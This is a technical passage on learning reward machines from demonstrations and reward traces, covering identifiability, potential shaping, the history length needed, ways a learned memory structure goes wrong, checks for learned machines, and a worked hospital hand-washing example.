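Anyone who knows the possible moves in the environment can test this equivalence by running both machines alongside it and exploring every reachable triple $(s,u_1,u_2)$ of an environment state and the two machine states. The machines are equivalent unless some reachable triple allows a next label on which their outputs differ. The shortest route to such a triple never repeats a triple, because any loop could be cut out. So if the machines disagree, some route of at most $|S|\,|U_1|\,|U_2|$ steps reveals it. For two three-state machines in the office grid, that is $108\cdot3\cdot3=972$ steps.

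The loop-cutting argument doesn't need the conversion that gave Xu and colleagues a limit of $2^{111}-1$ steps for the same case. The enormous episode length in their convergence theorem therefore comes from the method of proof. For a three-state task, the 1,000-step episodes in their office experiments were long enough to expose any disagreement.

For demonstrations, Shehab and colleagues define a weaker relation. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given labelled environment if their optimal policies induce the same prefix tree policy. "Optimal" here means optimal for the objective with an entropy bonus, which has exactly one optimal policy. Without the bonus, ties between actions would leave the expert's behaviour undefined.

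Two machines that give the same rewards on all attainable sequences are policy-equivalent. After any history, each continuation earns the same rewards under both machines, so the best achievable values and the expert's action probabilities are also the same. The converse is false, because in a task that never ends, adding 1 to every output changes every reward but not the policy.

### Reward values that leave the policy unchanged

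Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the machine has a single state, already has this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly how large it is. Suppose the expert's policy $\pi$ gives every action some probability, and choose any function $v(s)$ at all. Then

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

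is the only reward function for which $\pi$ is optimal and $v$ is the value function. The policy therefore contains no information about $v$.

The office grid has 432 unknown rewards, one for each cell and action. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per cell, or 324 in total, which leaves 108 numbers free, one for each cell. With two machine states, there are 216 pairs of cell and machine state, and so 216 free numbers.

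Some of these rewards are useless outside the original environment. Setting $v=0$ gives $f=\lambda\log\pi$, which rewards the expert for whatever it already does. If the walls were moved, an agent with this reward would make the same moves as before and walk into them.

Economists knew of the problem earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. For an expert with an entropy bonus, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the freedom in the reward takes only two forms, in both finite and continuous environments: changes to the reward in situations that never occur, and potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. The usual term for this freedom is partial identifiability, which appears in the titles of *Invariance in policy optimisation and partial identifiability in reward learning*,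 by Skalse and colleagues, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025).

A reward machine has less freedom, because its outputs may depend only on the machine state and the label. Most choices of $v$ would make the reward depend on the exact cell as well. But some shaping always remains possible. Give each machine state $u$ a number $\Phi(u)$, called its potential, and add

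$$\gamma\Phi(u')-\Phi(u)$$

to the reward whenever the machine goes from $u$ to $u'$. The label determines $u'$, so the result is still an ordinary reward machine. Over $T$ steps the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(u_{t+1})-\Phi(u_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(u_T)-\Phi(u_0),$$

because all the terms in between cancel. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(u_T)$ goes to zero. The return from the start therefore changes by $-\Phi(u_0)$ whatever the agent does. From a later point in machine state $u$, the remaining return changes by $-\Phi(u)$, again whatever the agent does next. The entropy bonus stays the same. All actions in a given situation gain or lose the same amount, so the optimal action probabilities don't change.

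Here is the coffee task with $\gamma=0.9$, a potential of 1 for having coffee, and a potential of 0 for having none and for the end of the episode:

| What happens | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets its coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| It takes another step with the coffee | 0 | −0.1 |
| It delivers the coffee | 1 | 0 |
| It breaks a decoration while carrying coffee | 0 | −1 |

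All other rewards stay at 0. The four-move route via the coffee machine has a return of $0.9^3=0.729$ under the original rewards and $0.9-0.1\cdot0.9-0.1\cdot0.81=0.729$ under the shaped ones. An expert with the shaped rewards delivers the coffee only to stop the penalties, but nobody could discover this from demonstrations. Someone who read the recovered rewards as a list of what the expert values would conclude that delivery is worth nothing.

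With $n$ working machine states, at least $n$ numbers remain free. In the reward-recovery equations for the office grid, at least two of the 234 unknowns can therefore take any value, even when the policy is known perfectly. Topper, Velasquez and Atia rule out many of the alternatives by having the user assume that the outputs take only a few possible values.

### Memory that demonstrations cannot reveal

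The potentials in the coffee example belong to a machine that the task needs anyway. The same formula also works with an automaton unrelated to the task, in which case the formula creates memory that never affects behaviour.

Suppose that the office pays 1 on every visit, with or without coffee, and that the task never ends. This reward is Markovian. Now take an automaton with two states, $u_0$ before the agent has collected the mail and $u_1$ afterwards, and set $\Phi(u_0)=0$, $\Phi(u_1)=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Adding $\gamma\Phi(u')-\Phi(u)$ gives these rewards:

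| Label | Original reward | Shaped reward before the mail | Shaped reward after the mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| mail | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| office | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The shaped reward depends on history, since the same step into the office pays 1 or 0.9. But collecting the mail brings no advantage. The agent receives 0.9 at once and then pays 0.1 on every later step. Discounted to the moment of the pickup, those payments add up to

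$$0.1\,(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\cdots)=0.9.$$

An expert with the shaped reward therefore behaves exactly like an expert with the original one. It acts the same way in any given cell before and after the mail, so no pair of histories forms a negative example, and the SAT search accepts a machine with one state however long the demonstrations are. Two reward traces are enough to reveal the memory. The trace "office" has reward 1 and the trace "mail, office" has rewards 0.9 and 0.9, so no machine with one state fits both.

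The two machines are policy-equivalent but give different rewards, and this time one has an extra state. The automaton can also be arbitrarily large, so every task, even one that needs no memory, is policy-equivalent to machines with a thousand states that all matter for the reward. Choosing the smallest machine picks one of them, but the demonstrations give no evidence for that choice.

Memory can also fail to show in behaviour even when nothing cancels. If the expert has nothing left to gain after either a success or a failure, it acts the same way after both, and a learner may treat the two as the same state. This happened in a block-stacking task.

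### How much history is enough

Policy equivalence is the most that demonstrations can establish. Shehab and colleagues prove that a finite amount of history achieves it. Suppose that the true machine has at most $u_{\max}$ states, and that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities after every attainable label sequence of up to

$$l^*=|S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

labels. Then the machine that the learner recovers is policy-equivalent to the true one.

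The proof cuts loops, as in the version for unknown labels by Shehab and colleagues. Suppose a candidate machine fits every negative example up to this length but sends both histories of a longer negative example to the same machine state. Each history passes through triples of the environment state, the true machine's state and the candidate's state, and there are at most $l^*$ of these triples. Cutting out the loops therefore gives two histories within the permitted length that end in the same triples as before. The expert still acts differently after these histories, but the candidate still sends both to the same state, which contradicts the assumption that it fits every negative example up to this length.

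Counting pairs of an environment state and one machine state would not be enough, because steps that form a loop in the candidate machine may move the true machine to a new state. Cutting them out would then change what the expert does.

The proof settles the transitions, and the learner copies the expert's action probabilities onto them. The theorem also needs rewards that make the copied policy optimal. The formula by Cao and colleagues always gives such rewards if they may depend on the environment state and the action. But when the learned machine has merged states of the true one, the proof doesn't show that outputs based only on the machine state and the label are always enough. Shehab and colleagues note that their procedure also works with the more general outputs.

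### The patrol task with and without a hallway

For the patrol of rooms A, B, C and D on a 4-by-4 grid, with a limit of four machine states, the theorem requires histories of $16\cdot4^2=256$ labels. With four possible labels, there are about $10^{154}$ sequences of that length, too many to record.

Histories of up to six labels were enough, and there are at most 5,460 of these. The solver found six machines that fit, all renamings of the true machine.

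This result proves that six labels are enough, although the theorem's bound is 256. The true machine is always among the solutions, so if the solutions are all renamings of one machine, that machine is the true one. This argument applies whenever the solver can list every solution, so it is far more useful in practice than the bound.

This conclusion, however, depends on the limit of four states. If an agent patrolled in this order for two laps and then reversed direction, a record of its six-label histories would look exactly the same as for the ordinary patrol, because two laps take at least eight steps. The solver would again find six renamings of the four-state machine, all of them wrong. To rule out larger machines, the learner has to raise the limit and list the solutions again, which may require longer histories.

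The layout of the environment also matters. Shehab and colleagues moved the same task to a 3-by-3 grid with a hallway between the rooms. The hallway has its own label, H, which never changes the machine state. The shortest way to reach the state after room C is now A, H, B, H, C instead of A, B, C. The learner again recovered the true machine up to renaming, this time from histories of up to nine labels:

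| | Rooms that touch | Rooms with a hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 16 | 9 |
| Length that the theorem requires | 256 | 144 |
| Shortest lap, in labels | 4 | 7 |
| Length that was enough | 6 | 9 |
| Negative examples | 7,264 | 241,435 |

The theorem's requirement is lower with the hallway because the grid has fewer cells, but the learner used longer histories, so the requirement is a poor guide to how much to record. In both versions, the sufficient history length was two labels more than the shortest lap. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a sensible first guess is the length of the shortest route through every stage of the task, plus a few steps. Histories shorter than that route cannot show how the expert behaves in the later stages.

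### What a second environment can settle

Policy equivalence is relative to a particular environment, so data from another environment can narrow the class of equivalent machines. The clearest gain comes when the new environment makes new label sequences attainable. For example, in a building where the agent can reach the office without passing the coffee machine, an expert who needs coffee makes a detour, while one who doesn't goes straight to the office. The learner should compare histories only within one building, because the best action in a cell depends on the layout. But the negative examples from all buildings constrain the same transition table, provided the labels mean the same thing in each building.

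A second environment can also settle reward values. Cao and colleagues consider two experts with the same reward $f(s,a)$ whose environments or discount factors differ. Write $\tilde p$ and $\tilde\gamma$ for the second expert's transition probabilities and discount factor. The two experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

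holds for all states and actions only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The left side is a change in the reward to which the first expert would not react, and the right side is such a change for the second expert. The condition therefore means that any change other than a constant would alter the behaviour of at least one of them.

For two layouts of the office grid, this gives 432 equations in 216 unknowns, so the condition will usually hold if the actions' effects vary enough. But *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the reward stays ambiguous whenever two non-trivial potentials, one for each environment, produce the same shaped reward. Even when the condition holds, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward if the environments are almost alike.

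Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study which environments to teach in when rewards are weighted sums of known features. Feedback in one environment can only compare trajectories that are possible there. If a change in the weights affects none of these comparisons, even unlimited feedback will not detect it, but feedback in a second environment may. In their example, two grids have the same white and grey cells in different arrangements. Every reward that fits all the optimal behaviour in the first grid also does so in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first, so teaching in the first grid is enough for both.

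They then generated 50 layouts of a 6-by-6 grid and kept 10 for testing. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the layout that adds the most new constraints on the reward. With demonstrations as feedback, it used 4.3 layouts on average over ten runs, and the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in the test layouts. Choosing feedback at random with the same budget used 5.2 layouts and gave worse results, so the choice of layouts mattered more than their number. This shows how informative well-chosen layouts can be, but the algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the true reward. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner creates the variety itself by changing the environment that another player faces.

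These results are for rewards without memory and apply only partly to reward machines. Cao and colleagues assume that an action in a given state earns the same reward in both environments. A reward machine bases the reward on the label of the place where the agent arrives, so the reward can change if the action leads to a different place in the second environment. The reasoning of Larian and colleagues fits better because, once a machine's transitions are known, the return is a weighted sum of its outputs. Each output is weighted by how often the machine uses it, with later uses discounted.

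The same reasoning shows that new layouts can't reveal shaping by machine state. Such shaping changes the return of every trajectory by the same amount, $-\Phi(u_0)$, whatever the layout. The mail memory from the earlier example would therefore stay hidden in any number of buildings, as long as the experts have the same discount factor.

A different discount factor exposes it, because the bonus and the charges no longer cancel:

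| Expert's discount factor | Bonus for the mail | Later charges, discounted to the pickup | Net value of the mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 9.9 | −9.0 |

An impatient expert would tend to fetch the mail, and a very patient one would avoid it. Either expert acts differently before and after the pickup, which produces the missing negative examples. The ambiguity is serious because an agent that has to plan with a new discount factor needs to know which of the two rewards is real.

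Deadlines have a similar effect. If the task stops after ten steps, an expert who holds the mail at the end avoids the remaining charges, which is worth $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, at the start. Cao and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the behaviour of a single expert with a fixed deadline determines the reward up to a constant. For example, it is enough that moves are deterministic, the agent can stay where it starts, and the deadline leaves more than enough time to reach every state, provided the reward does not change over time and the learner knows of any extra reward given at the end. The record must also include the time left at each step, because the expert's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches.

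## How a wrong memory structure is learned and how to detect it

A learned machine can be wrong in two ways. It can have spurious memory, meaning it distinguishes between histories that the true task treats as the same, or missing memory, meaning it lacks a distinction that the true task makes. The step counter from the coffee example has both problems, because it tracks the number of steps but not the coffee. It still fitted its first two traces perfectly, so a good fit is weak evidence that the memory is right.

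### Distinctions that the data never reveal

A search for the smallest machine merges any histories that the data don't require it to separate. Shehab and colleagues encountered this with a simulated robot that stacks three blocks. The robot should build arrangement a and then arrangement b, without building arrangement d along the way. All other arrangements have the label I. After a success, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it builds d, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. The true machine has four states: start, a built, success and failure.

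The solver received the expert's policy for histories of up to eight labels. With a limit of three states, it found only one machine (apart from renamed copies), which uses the same state for success and failure. With a limit of four states, it found more than 1,000 machines.

The first version of the paper attributes these many solutions to an ambiguity in the task, while a later version points to insufficient depth. The difference matters, because longer histories would only help in the second case. For success and failure, the expert's objective settles the question. The machine never leaves either state, and the reward there is a constant $c$, which is 1 after success and 0 after failure. From then on, the expert maximizes

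$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(c+\lambda\mathcal H_t)\Big]=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\mathcal H_t\Big],$$

where $\mathcal H_t$ is the entropy of the action probabilities at time $t$. The first term doesn't depend on what the expert does. The second is largest when all nine actions are equally likely in every arrangement. The expert therefore acts at random after both outcomes, and no history of any length can produce a negative example that separates them.

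Longer histories may rule out some of the 1,000 machines, but hundreds would always remain. A fourth state isn't needed to explain the behaviour, so the solver can make it unreachable and fill in its transitions almost freely. Suppose d always ends the task and b has no effect before a. The non-stuttering constraint then leaves the unreachable state three possible successors for a, three for b, two for d and four for I, for 72 combinations in total. There are six ways to number the states, so at least 432 solutions would remain even with unlimited data. The true machine accounts for only six solutions, and the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer them.

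With suitable rewards, the merged machine also explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. A reward of 1 at every step from success onward has a discounted value of 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. A merged machine that gives 10 for completing b, 0.2 for building d and nothing afterwards therefore leads to the same behaviour, so the two machines are policy-equivalent in this environment.

The merger does harm once the robot has a decision to make after the task is over. Suppose someone adds a button that clears the table and starts the task again, and a new stack is complete eight steps after the robot presses it. Without the entropy bonus, the choices are worth:

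| Rewards in use | Situation | Leave the blocks | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| True machine | After success | 10 | 4.3 |
| True machine | After failure | 0 | 4.3 |
| Merged machine | After either | 0 | At least 4.3 |

A robot with the merged machine would clear away every finished stack. It would receive the true reward on one step in nine instead of on every step. An expert would press the button only after a failure, so demonstrations with the button would supply the missing negative example. Reward traces would distinguish the two cases even without a button, because the reward on the first step after the outcome is 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

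The same task also shows missing memory that more data could restore. Shehab and colleagues fitted three-state machines to simulated demonstrations. The number of solutions fell from 40 with 100 demonstrations to 4 with 1,000, and stayed at 4 with a million. Two of the four are the same machine with its states numbered differently, and that machine ignores d once the robot has built a.

Ruling out this machine requires two kinds of visit to arrangement a, one in which the robot has built d since first building a and one in which it hasn't. The expert moves at random in the first case and heads for b in the second. The first kind of visit is rare, because a robot moving at random among 60 arrangements is in any particular one only about one step in 60. Someone could produce such a visit by putting the blocks back into arrangement a by hand after the expert has built d.

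If the number of solutions stops falling as the data grow, that is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show which case applies. To tell, one has to find a history on which the remaining machines disagree and work out whether the expert would have any reason to act differently after it.

### Sensor errors and noisy rewards

Wrong labels tend to create spurious memory. Suppose each of the eight detectors in the office grid is wrong on 1% of steps. A trace of 20 steps contains 160 readings, so the probability that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.99^{160}$, or about 80%.

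A single error can be enough to add a state. Suppose the agent collects coffee and mail and then delivers the coffee, but the coffee sensor misses the coffee:

| Labels | Recorded rewards | Correct labels? |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | Yes |
| office, office | 0, 0 | Yes |
| mail, office | 0, 1 | No, the sensor missed the coffee |
| D, office | 0, 0 | Yes |
| D, mail, office | 0, 0, 0 | Yes |

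Two working states are enough without the third trace. Once that trace is included, "mail" has to lead to a state in which the office gives a reward of 1, unless the agent has been to D first. The smallest machine then has three states, and it describes a rule in which mail earns the delivery reward and a visit to D prevents this. The machine itself looks plausible because real tasks can have such rules.

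The wrong state depends on one trace, so we can find it by removing each trace in turn and fitting the machine again. In a record this short, removing either of the last two traces would also bring the machine down to two states. In a long record, many other traces would show what mail and D do, so only removing the faulty trace would have this effect.

A rule supported by only one trace can come from a rare but real event, such as a broken decoration, or from a random sensor error. Repeating the sequence distinguishes the two, because a real rule produces the same result again and a random error usually doesn't. Systematic errors are harder to catch this way. A camera that always misses the coffee machine in evening light will miss it again if someone repeats the test in the evening.

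Another sign of errors in the data is that the machine tends to keep growing as traces are added, until no machine fits at all. Fitting machines to a quarter, a half and all of the traces shows whether their size levels off. Parac and colleagues avoid this kind of overfitting by letting their learner leave unlikely traces unexplained.

Noise in the reward values has a similar effect, and its clearest symptom is one label sequence with several reward sequences. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* also shows in its proof that two machines have the same optimal policy if their expected rewards agree at every step of every label sequence. Extra states that differ only in how the rewards scatter around the same averages can therefore be merged without changing the optimal policy.

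Preprocessing can also create spurious memory from correct labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this problem when the learner collapses repeated labels. No training trace then contains the same label twice in a row, so any transition on a repeated label fits the training data. But the agent later runs the machine on uncollapsed labels. In the cookie hunt, it may spend seven steps in the hallway, and the machine could change state on each one.

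To prevent this, they add the non-stuttering constraint and leave the first label of each trace uncollapsed. Anyone with a finished machine can check for the problem by running the machine on the original traces and counting the state changes on repeated labels.

### Traces that come from one policy

An agent that practises with a machine mostly collects traces consistent with it. In the coffee task, the machine has two working states and nine labels, so it needs 18 transitions. The best route produces an empty label, "coffee", two more empty labels and "office", which together use only four of those transitions. The other 14 are still guesses even after a thousand deliveries by this route.

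Random actions do little to fill these gaps. If the agent chooses at random among four actions on 10% of its steps, it takes any particular off-route action 2.5% of the time. A particular detour of five such actions has a probability of $0.025^5$, or about 1 in 100 million. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a guarantee for their objective that requires every action to keep some minimum probability. This agent meets that requirement, but the guarantee also assumes an unlimited number of traces.

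The extra traces that Prob-IRM generates from its current machine don't fill the gaps either. If the machine is wrong, these traces contain the same error and count as evidence for it. A machine should be judged only on traces from the environment.

A simple test is to count how often each of the machine's transitions is used in the record and mark those that are never used. Ordinary test traces from the same agent won't reveal errors in the marked transitions, since those transitions don't occur in them either. Detecting such errors requires traces from a different policy. If random actions from the start of the episode rarely get far, it is better to let the trained agent reach a later stage of the task and then switch to random actions. If the machine predicts rewards well on the agent's usual traces but badly on the new ones, its training data were too narrow.

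### Several experts in one data set

Demonstrations from several people can appear to depend on memory even if none of them uses any. Suppose two experts pass the same junction repeatedly. One turns left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, regardless of what happened before. Each provides half of the demonstrations, and the learner doesn't know who made which.

Before the first turn, the chance of a left turn is 0.5. A left turn then raises the probability that this is the first expert to 0.9, so the chance that the next turn is also left is

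$$0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.1=0.82.$$

After a right turn it is $0.1\cdot0.9+0.9\cdot0.1=0.18$. Longer histories make the identity of the expert clearer:

| Turns so far | Chance that the next turn is left |
|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.11 |
| Right | 0.18 |
| None, or one of each in either order | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.82 |
| Left, left | 0.89 |

With $\alpha=0.001$, the confidence test of Shehab and colleagues would accept "left" and "right" as a negative example after only 41 visits each. The pooled behaviour does differ, but concluding from this that an expert remembers the last turn is a mistake.

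The learned machine also gains states as the data set grows. The chance of a left turn depends on the number of left turns minus the number of right turns. This difference has no upper limit, so no finite machine can reproduce the pooled behaviour exactly. Telling a history of one left turn from a history of two takes about 3,400 visits after each history, so a larger data set would add a state.

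The best check is to fit each person's demonstrations separately, which makes the apparent memory in the example disappear. If nobody recorded who made which demonstration, checking whether the order of events matters can help. In the pooled data, "left, right" and "right, left" have the same effect on the next turn because both provide the same evidence about the expert. Many real tasks, such as visiting rooms in a fixed order, don't have this symmetry. But a task that only counts events has it too, so the symmetry alone doesn't prove that the data come from several people.

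An accidental turn is more informative. If the environment sometimes pushes the expert left, the push doesn't depend on which expert is acting. With two memoryless experts, the chance that the next turn is left stays at 0.5 after a push, whereas it would be 0.82 with one expert who responds to the last turn. Slips in a random environment therefore provide natural experiments, as long as the record includes the action the expert intended.

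Shehab and colleagues' data came from ten mice, so some of the change that their two-state machine describes could reflect differences between mice. Checking this would take more data, because the 200 trajectories contain only 4,400 steps, or about 440 per mouse, spread over 127 locations. Each mouse therefore made fewer than four visits per location on average. The confidence test requires at least 21 visits after each of two histories, so only the most visited locations could produce a negative example for a single mouse.

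### Hidden facts and habits

An expert may also remember something that has nothing to do with the reward. Suppose a sign at the entrance sometimes warns that the short corridor is wet. On those days the expert stops to read it and later takes the long corridor. If the labels include "stopped at the entrance" but the environment state doesn't include the sign, the learned machine will contain a rule to take the long corridor after stopping at the entrance. Adding the sign to the environment state removes the need for this memory. Asking the experts what they could see and hear helps, since the recording may not show it.

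This kind of memory is useful in the cookie hunt. An expert who finds the blue room empty goes to the green room next, so demonstrations will lead to a machine with several states, although one state is enough to predict every reward. The extra states don't describe what earns a reward, but an agent that cannot see the other rooms needs them. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* treats the two kinds of memory as separate machines. If rewards are available, one can check whether a smaller machine also predicts them. If it does, the larger machine's extra states describe the world or the expert, although the expert may have good reasons for using them.

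Habits are harder to recognize. Suppose that two doors are equally convenient and the expert switches doors on 90% of visits. The expert's actions then really do depend on the past, and the learner is right to add a state. The problem comes when the learner looks for rewards. For an expert with an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda=1$, a preference of 90% to 10% means that switching is worth

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx2.2$$

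more than using the same door again. If a delivery is worth 1, the fitted rewards would make switching doors more than twice as valuable as delivering the coffee.

One way to test for a habit is to make it take more effort, for example by blocking the direct path to one door. If the expert stops switching doors when switching takes ten extra steps, the preference was much weaker than the fitted rewards imply. If the expert keeps switching, there may be a reason, such as a rule about using the doors equally, and it is worth asking the expert.

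### Events that always occur together

If two events always happen on the same step, the learner can't tell from the data which of them the task requires. Suppose the agent gets coffee whenever, and only when, it passes a certain doorway. The record then contains the label {coffee, doorway} but never {coffee} or {doorway} alone. The machine has to change state on the combined label, but it can either change or stay on each of the other two. Four machines therefore fit the record, in which delivery requires coffee, the doorway, either one, or both on the same step. With three such events, six combinations never occur and $2^6=64$ machines fit.

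A solver that lists all solutions will show these alternatives, while one that returns a single machine will pick one arbitrarily. Telling which is correct requires a trace in which one event occurs without the other.

Imitation learning, where a model learns to predict an expert's next action directly, has a closely related problem that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a model may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. They found that extra information, such as the expert's previous action, could make a model perform worse. To solve this, they compared the possible explanations by running policies in the environment or by asking the expert.

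Wen and colleagues described a common form of this in 2020 and called it the copycat problem. Experts usually continue what they are doing, so the previous action is a good guess for the next one. If an expert changes action once every 20 steps, copying the previous action is right 95% of the time, but a model that only copies never changes its action.

A reward machine can contain the same mistake if its events include consequences of the expert's own actions, such as "gripper closed" or "car stopped". A state entered after "car stopped" may predict the recorded behaviour well because stopped cars mostly stay stopped. When an agent drives with this machine, the agent's own stops keep the machine in that state. The typical symptom is that the machine predicts recorded actions accurately but leads to poor results when an agent uses it.

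In 2022, Swamy and colleagues connected this to experts who know more than the learner. They showed that a model trained only on recordings can treat its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them, and keep repeating them. Models that practise in the environment during training recover better. An agent using the machine from the two pooled experts would behave the same way. Its first turn would be a coin toss, and the result would then lead it to turn the same way again.

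### Checking a learned machine

The usual check, error on data that the learner hasn't seen, mainly detects states that fit sensor errors or noise. It misses most of the other problems, because the new traces usually come from the same people, the same policy and the same building. The memory created by pooled experts even improves the predictions. The following checks cover more of the causes, starting with the cheapest:

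1. **Measure the error on held-out traces for each machine size.** Set aside whole episodes, and preferably all the episodes of some demonstrators. If the error keeps falling beyond the chosen size, the machine probably lacks memory. If it rises, the larger machines are fitting noise.

2. **List all the smallest solutions, and then allow one more state.** Remove unreachable states, merge equivalent ones and discard solutions that differ only in their names. For each remaining pair, find the shortest attainable sequence on which the machines disagree. Someone who knows the task can often say at once which machine is right. In the block-stacking task, this check would show that some four-state machines separate success from failure, which the three-state machine does not.

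3. **Merge pairs of states and see what changes.** Merge each pair in the same way as RPNI does. Then count the traces or negative examples that no longer fit, and test how well an agent does the task with the smaller machine.

4. **Change one past event and keep the rest the same.** Hand the agent coffee without letting it pass the doorway, or push the expert left at the junction. Then bring the agent or expert to the same environment state as before and compare the rewards or actions. If nothing changes, that event was probably only a stand-in for something else. Several repetitions are necessary if the expert's behaviour varies.

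5. **Try a changed environment.** Work out the best policy for each remaining machine in several possible layouts, and use a layout where the policies differ clearly. For demonstrations, record the expert there. If rewards are available, let an agent follow each policy and compare the predicted rewards with the actual ones.

The third check gives two results, and they are most useful together:

| Traces that no longer fit | Agent's performance | Likely explanation |
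|---|---|---|
| Many | Worse | The task needs the distinction |
| Many | Unchanged | Pooled experts, a habit, or a rule that doesn't matter in this environment |
| Few | Worse | A rare but important event |
| Few | Unchanged | A sensor error, or a rare event that the agent's route avoids |

Unchanged performance is therefore not enough reason to delete a state. In the earlier recharge task, an agent performed perfectly with a wrong rule about water. If few traces support a state, those traces should be repeated before the state is deleted. If the state survives, the changed environment in the last check should put the agent in the situation the state describes, for example by placing water on the only route to the charger.

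Choosing histories for the fourth check can be partly automated. The procedure that Shehab and colleagues use when labels are unknown searches for pairs of histories that split the remaining candidates, and it works just as well with known labels. But it only considers candidates within the limit on machine states, and it assumes that the expert's behaviour depends only on the environment state and the machine state. Pooled experts and hidden facts violate that assumption, so it is best to check for them before using queries to choose between machines.

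## From a fitted machine to what a person wanted

A machine can pass all of these checks and still misdescribe what the person wanted. A good fit shows what the expert does in one environment, while a wish also applies to situations the expert has never faced. To get from one to the other, we have to assume at least four things:

- The labels include everything that the wish depends on.
- The person's actions or ratings express the wish, apart from random mistakes.
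- The person knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
- If the person had wanted something else, the recorded situations would have shown it.

The second assumption also applies to comparisons. Larian and colleagues model both demonstrations and comparisons as choices that become more likely the more reward they bring, so a systematic error of judgment makes the model wrong for both.

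### Washing before entering a ward

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to learn from a porter who follows the rule "do not enter the ward after handling waste unless you have washed". In the old building, a junction is one step from the front door, the waste room, a basin and the ward. Half of the porter's rounds go from the front door straight to the ward, and the rest go from the waste room to the basin and then to the ward. The events are "waste", "wash" and "ward".

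Over 200 rounds, the porter leaves the junction 300 times, 200 for the ward and 100 for the basin. A memoryless model can only reproduce these proportions. With an entropy weight of 1, one reward that fits them is the logarithm of each action's probability, −0.41 for going to the ward and −1.10 for going to the basin. A robot that maximizes this reward never washes, because a trip to the basin lowers its total reward by 1.10 and returns it to the same choice. It therefore enters the ward soiled on half of its rounds, even in the old building.

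The minimal machine does much better. At the junction, the porter acts differently after "waste" than at the start of a round or after "waste, wash". Two machine states, clean and soiled, explain this. If the machine is non-stuttering, the two negative examples also determine every transition on "waste" and "wash", so the learner recovers exactly the memory that the rule needs.

The rewards are less certain. Suppose entering the ward clean is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. Washing first delays the entry by two steps, which reduces its value to about 0.90. A porter who always washes therefore reveals only that entering soiled is worth less than 0.90. In a new building with the basin ten steps from the junction, washing first is worth only $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. Three machines with the same memory then recommend different things:

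| Reward for entering soiled | Old building | Basin ten steps away | No basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wash | Enter soiled | Enter soiled |
| 0 | Wash | Wash | Entering and staying out are equally good |
| −10 | Wash | Wash | Stay out |

Only the last machine treats the rule as a prohibition. If the porter sometimes slipped, the frequency of the slips could narrow down the reward, but only if it reflected how much the porter thought was at stake.

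The porter may also have been following a different rule, such as "always wash after handling waste". Every recorded round ended at the ward, so the two rules led to the same behaviour. They would lead to different behaviour in a new building where some rounds end at a loading bay. The new building might also have hand gel dispensers, which the event list doesn't include.

### The same problem in a published experiment

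The recharge task, in which a robot that gets wet must dry off before charging, has the same structure as the ward rule. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) fitted automata to five demonstrations of this task by merging the states of a prefix tree. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how readily states are merged.

With $\alpha=0.4$, the automaton learned from the five demonstrations included the drying rule but also required the robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the drying carpet. This extra requirement was spurious memory, learned because every demonstration that included the carpet happened to end this way. With $\alpha=4$, the automaton learned from the same demonstrations required only that the robot reach a charger, so it lacked the memory needed for the drying rule. Watanabe and colleagues describe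 the choice of $\alpha$ as an open problem.

They supply the safety rule separately, as an automaton that the learner runs alongside the prefix tree. The learner merges two states only if the safety automaton is in the same state at both. With $\alpha=4$, this produced a small automaton that kept the drying rule. Imposing the rule after learning also guaranteed safety, but produced 13 states and distorted the learned preferences between routes. Both approaches preserve a rule that someone already knows, rather than inferring it.

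The researchers also planned routes on new maps, including one where lava forced the robot to use a different charger, and every plan was correct. However, they chose an automaton they knew to be close to the true one, which is impossible when the true one is unknown.

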